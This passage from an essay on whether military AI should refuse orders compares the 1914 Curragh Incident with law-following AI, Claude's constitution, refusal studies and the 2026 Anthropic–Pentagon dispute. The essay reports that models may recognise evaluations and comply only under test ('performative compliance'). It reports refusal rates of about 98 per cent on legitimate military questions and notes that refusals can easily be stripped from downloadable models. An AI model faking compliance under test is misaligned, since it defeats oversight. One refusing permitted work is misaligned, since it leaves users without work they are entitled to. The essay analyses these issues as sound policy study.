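- Many independent groups should test the systems in a very wide range of situations before anyone deploys them.

Several of these rules preserve people's ability to refuse rather than create a substitute for it. If Asquith's government had owned autonomous weapons and followed the rule about citizens, it could not have used them against the Ulster Volunteers and would still have needed Gough's officers. Passing orders through junior officers would leave each of them able to refuse. The off-switch only stops a machine, so it guards against a system that acts against orders but does not help a leader overcome a refusal.

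### How much a machine should judge for itself

Forethought also wants autonomous systems to refuse some orders even when a military leader insists that they are legal. In 2025, armed forces instead designed AI only to follow instructions and made human operators responsible for obeying the law.

The Pentagon would leave the judgement with commanders. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. This contract term does not require a system to obey an illegal order, but in practice it means that the supplier adds no limits of its own and the department decides, at least at first, what is lawful. The case for it resembles Asquith's in March 1914, since voters can remove ministers but did not elect the company that trained the system. However, a system that simply took its commander's word on the law would be a weaker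 check than a private soldier, whom American law already requires to disobey a manifestly unlawful order.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues proposed a stricter design, an agent that would refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the people it works for. Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that O'Keefe and his colleagues fear "AI henchmen", agents that serve their masters even when the task is illegal, and expect some customers to want them. The law would put duties directly on AI agents without giving them a person's rights. For high-risk government uses, the authorities would certify an agent before deployment, because violations can be hard to detect afterwards and legal immunities may block any remedy. O'Keefe and his colleagues prefer the law to a developer's own values because the law is made through a public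 political process, while AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group.

Hernandez Delgado thinks the legal half of this is feasible, since Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts already bear duties without being legal persons. Her main doubts are technical. An agent that follows the letter of the law may find a way round it, but following its spirit requires the moral judgements that the proposal set out to avoid. She also sees no evidence that developers can train a model to obey the law more reliably than to hold good values.

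The law is least helpful in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what is legal. Forethought considers three ways for an AI to settle such cases and finds a danger in each. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the author gets too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it interprets the text itself, someone may exploit a loophole. Forethought recommends a very large effort to find awkward cases in advance. This would help but is unlikely to find them all.

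In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a check outside the model. They suggest registering each AI system to an identified legal person, who could withdraw the system's authority, and testing its acts, as it performs them, against legal rules that computers can apply. An outside check is probably easier to inspect than a model's training, but an army that controlled the rules could rewrite them.

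### The soldier in Claude's constitution

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, has gone further and trains its general models to refuse on ethical grounds as well. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and conduct the company wants Claude to have in *Claude's Constitution*. They share Forethought's worry that AI could replace the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and they want Claude to think of itself as one of those hands. They write that just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

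The rule is absolute only for flagrant attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate control. In other cases Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether elections, courts or the press can check them, and whether they are acting openly. It may weigh these things even where the law does not require them, because laws can get worse or fail to account for what AI can do.

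Askell and colleagues also restrict how Claude may refuse. It may object or decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would, but it must not lie to the people entitled to oversee it, sabotage a task, secretly hold back effort, or resist a legitimate attempt to stop or retrain it. Ideally it should raise doubts before it starts, because a half-finished task can do more harm than a finished one. For now, they rank respect for human oversight above Claude's broader ethical judgement, since training is imperfect and nobody can yet verify that a model's values are good.

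By these standards, Gough's letter of 20 March 1914 was an acceptable refusal because it was open, but Henry Wilson's secret help to the opposition was not acceptable. The standards would also count against Gough's use of his bargaining position on 23 March to get a promise about policy.

Critics have asked what entitles a company to write such rules. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, point out that Anthropic itself drafts, applies and revises the document, whereas a state's constitution divides those powers among different people. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, summarises the arrangement as "Anthropic decides". He notes that in 2023 the company helped to run an experiment in which about a thousand Americans contributed principles for an AI model. Only about half of their list overlapped with Anthropic's own, and he complains that the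 2026 document ignores the result.

The document may not apply to soldiers' use of Claude. It covers Anthropic's general models, and the company told *TIME* that models for the American military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Klaassen and Schroeder add that Anthropic's court filings described Claude in government settings as "less prone to refuse" requests that would be prohibited for civilians. An army has good reasons to want this, because much of its ordinary work would look alarming coming from a member of the public. But the comparison with the soldier and the protesters may then not hold for the version of Claude that soldiers use.

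A company lacks public authority, as critics say, but a government that wrote the limits on its own machines could also remove them. Abiri would have public institutions write the limits, possibly with citizens helping to draft the principles. A legislature is the obvious candidate, since it has public authority and is at least partly independent of the ministers who command the army. Parliament held a similar power over the British army through the annual Army Act, although the plan to use that power in 1914 shows that a party can abuse it too.

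### What tests of refusal have found

*From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Gaitan and Coronado, June 2025) tested eight leading language models with requests that plainly broke international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and prisoners in war. Most of the models refused, though some explained their refusals much better than others. A standard safety instruction improved most models' explanations, but requests in technical language or for computer code still exposed weaknesses. This matters for a military system because a staff officer's request is likely to be technical and unlikely to be openly criminal.

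*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) treats refusal as a fault. Veterans of the American army and special forces wrote legitimate military questions, and the researchers tested thirty-one public models and three military ones on them. The highest refusal rate was about 98 per cent. The researchers then removed the refusals from a military version of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, and its performance on other military tasks fell by about 2 per cent.

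The two studies need to be read together, because a model that refused every question about weapons would score perfectly on refusing unlawful requests but be useless to an army. A fair test therefore has to mix lawful and unlawful requests. The second study also suggests that anyone who can alter their copy of a model may be able to remove its capacity to refuse quite easily, whether they are a leader planning a coup or an army with honest reasons.

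Good test results may also be misleading. Hernandez Delgado cites a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues as evidence that capable models can recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to pass it. She calls this danger "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during testing and breaks it when oversight weakens. She therefore wants developers to keep monitoring models after deployment and to restrict what the models can do.

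### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of who may set limits on military AI reached the courts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the appeal court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

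Anthropic said it would not let its technology choose targets and fire without a human making the decision, because it did not believe the technology was ready. It also ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth publicly accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic denied having the means to do this.

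On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Governments had traditionally kept this label for foreign adversaries, and Abiri writes that no American company had received it before. The department signed a contract with Anthropic's rival OpenAI for replacement systems. Claude was still helping American forces assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran that month, because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems for the military to remove at once.

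Anthropic sued in California and Washington over two parallel designations. In late August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the judge thought the government was punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising its negotiating position.

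The appeal court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national-security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also said that he had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

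Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition still appeared to be undecided in early December 2026, which left the September ruling in place.

The government was always free to buy its AI from someone else. The lawsuits are about whether it could also exclude Anthropic from its contractors' work. A ruling for Anthropic would not settle who should decide how an army uses AI.

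### A supplier's refusal and a system's refusal

The refusal in this dispute came from Anthropic's leaders, not its AI. They turned down a contract term while the AI went on processing targets. Abiri makes the same distinction when he says that Anthropic's limits on the military were in its contract and that its constitution played no part.

A supplier refuses in public and in advance, and the customer can argue, go elsewhere or go to court, as both sides did here. A system refuses when it receives an instruction, possibly during an operation or in a case that no contract foresaw. The advantage is that a system can refuse even where its supplier cannot see what the customer is doing. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) argues that universally accepted protections inside an AI system would guarantee human rights better than contract terms, because outsiders find it so hard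 to monitor a state's conduct in national security. It also criticises Anthropic's terms for protecting only Americans from mass surveillance, when human rights law covers foreigners too.

However, a system can judge a request only on the information it has. Askell and colleagues admit that Claude often has limited context and cannot always check what people tell it. An officer on his way to Belfast in 1914 knew roughly where he was going and whom he might have to fight, but a model asked to compare railway timetables or sort a list of names may not be able to tell that it is helping to plan an attack.

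Anthropic's terms resembled the guarantee that Gough obtained on 23 March 1914 in that both limited in advance what the government could do with a force it relied on. But Asquith's objection to Gough does not apply to Anthropic, which was not in the government's service as an officer is and, like any business, could decline to sell on terms it disliked. In this respect it was more like Lord Effingham, who left the king to find another officer. The comparison with Gough fits better when the government cannot find a replacement in time. The department could sign a new contract within weeks, but it gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and an operation that began in that period had to use Claude or do without it.

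### Refusal in Ulster by design

The Curragh Incident complicates the case for military AI that can refuse orders. Forethought is concerned about a leader who seizes power illegally. In 1914, however, the officers' refusal blocked an elected government whose bill was going through Parliament, and it helped a minority that had armed itself to resist the resulting law. Whether an AI system's ability to refuse is a safeguard therefore depends on which orders it refuses.

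The table shows how three designs would probably have treated four possible orders in Ulster.

| Order | Accepts its commander's view of the law | Judges the law itself | Also judges legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the arms depots | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| Fire on peaceful Orange demonstrators | Obeys if told that it is lawful | Refuses | Refuses |
| Impose Home Rule by force while it was still a bill | Obeys if told that it is lawful | Refuses | Refuses |
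| Put down armed resistance once Home Rule was in force | Obeys | Obeys | Uncertain |

Gough's guarantee was about the last of these. A system that followed the law would have gone north with the police, as ministers wanted. A system that applied Anthropic's tests of legitimacy would have found evidence for both sides. The bill had a Commons majority and an election was due by the end of 1915, but voters had not yet had a chance to vote on it, and ministers had told the public less than they knew about the troop movements. Gough's officers could have applied the same tests honestly and still refused.

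This is a good argument for the law-following design, which would have stopped a massacre without giving the machine a say over Home Rule. But a machine that obeyed every lawful order would also remove the pressure on a government to avoid orders that are lawful but disastrous. In 1914, the doubts of human officers made civil war less likely. Ministers with an obedient army might have pressed on against 100,000 armed men and started one.

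### Copies of one model

The officers of 1914 gave different answers, and some changed theirs. The answers of an army that ran on copies of one model would vary much less. Askell and colleagues say that Claude's decisions are more like policies than individual choices, because many people send it similar requests, and that its errors can repeat across conversations.

To illustrate the difference, suppose an operation needs at least 80 of 100 units, and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order. The second row of the table is based on a 10 per cent chance that each unit wrongly refuses a lawful order.

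| Order | Chance that it succeeds if units decide separately | Chance that it succeeds if all copies decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal, 30 per cent chance of refusal | About 2 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Lawful, 10 per cent chance of refusal | Over 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

Separate units do better than identical copies on both orders. About thirty of them refuse the illegal order, which is enough to stop it, and the ten or so that wrongly refuse the lawful one do little harm. Identical copies all give the same answer, so if one is wrong, they all are. Real soldiers and models fall between these extremes. Gough's officers influenced one another, and copies of a model can answer differently when they receive different information or when the wording changes.

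There would be no Fergusson to divide the copies, but a commander could change every copy's answer at once by changing their training or standing instructions. A false statement in those instructions, like Fergusson's mistaken assurance that the King had approved the orders, would reach every copy. Forethought expects that a leader might use AI to write convincing justifications for a coup, which would make such deception easier.

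Buying from several suppliers would restore some of the variety and stop one company's refusal, or one model's error, from paralysing an army. But in the threshold model, it also gives a government more replacements at short notice. If one supplier's systems refused an order, a leader could give it to another supplier's systems. Having several suppliers is therefore a safeguard against a coup only if all or nearly all of their systems refuse the same illegal orders. This means Forethought's rules depend on a common legal standard as well as on competition.

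### Asking the forbidden question

Finding out whether a model will refuse an order requires asking it the kind of hypothetical question that the Army Order of 27 March 1914 banned. Forethought recommends asking models huge numbers of these questions, including absurd and controversial ones. Askell and colleagues want Claude to predict its own behaviour accurately when asked.

The reasons for the ban on asking soldiers in advance whether they would obey mostly do not apply to machines. Unlike Paget's officers, a model has no career to lose by its answer, and testing one copy does not reveal its answer to the others. An army can replace a soldier who refuses an order, but if it has never tested its machines, it might find that they all refuse at once.

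Officers' and models' answers are both unreliable. Fergusson persuaded ten officers of one regiment to change their answers within a day, and a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test. For this reason Askell and colleagues ask Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but asking for this does not prove that Claude will do it.

The results would also be useful to a government with bad intentions, because ministers who knew exactly which orders each system refused could buy the most compliant one or have the refusals removed. Forethought proposes giving the full rules for military systems to several trusted bodies, including legislators from all the major parties, and publishing a version without the secret parts. Opponents could then object to a system's limits before the army used it. In 1914 the Commons did not learn what Gough's officers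 would refuse to do until after the troops had moved.
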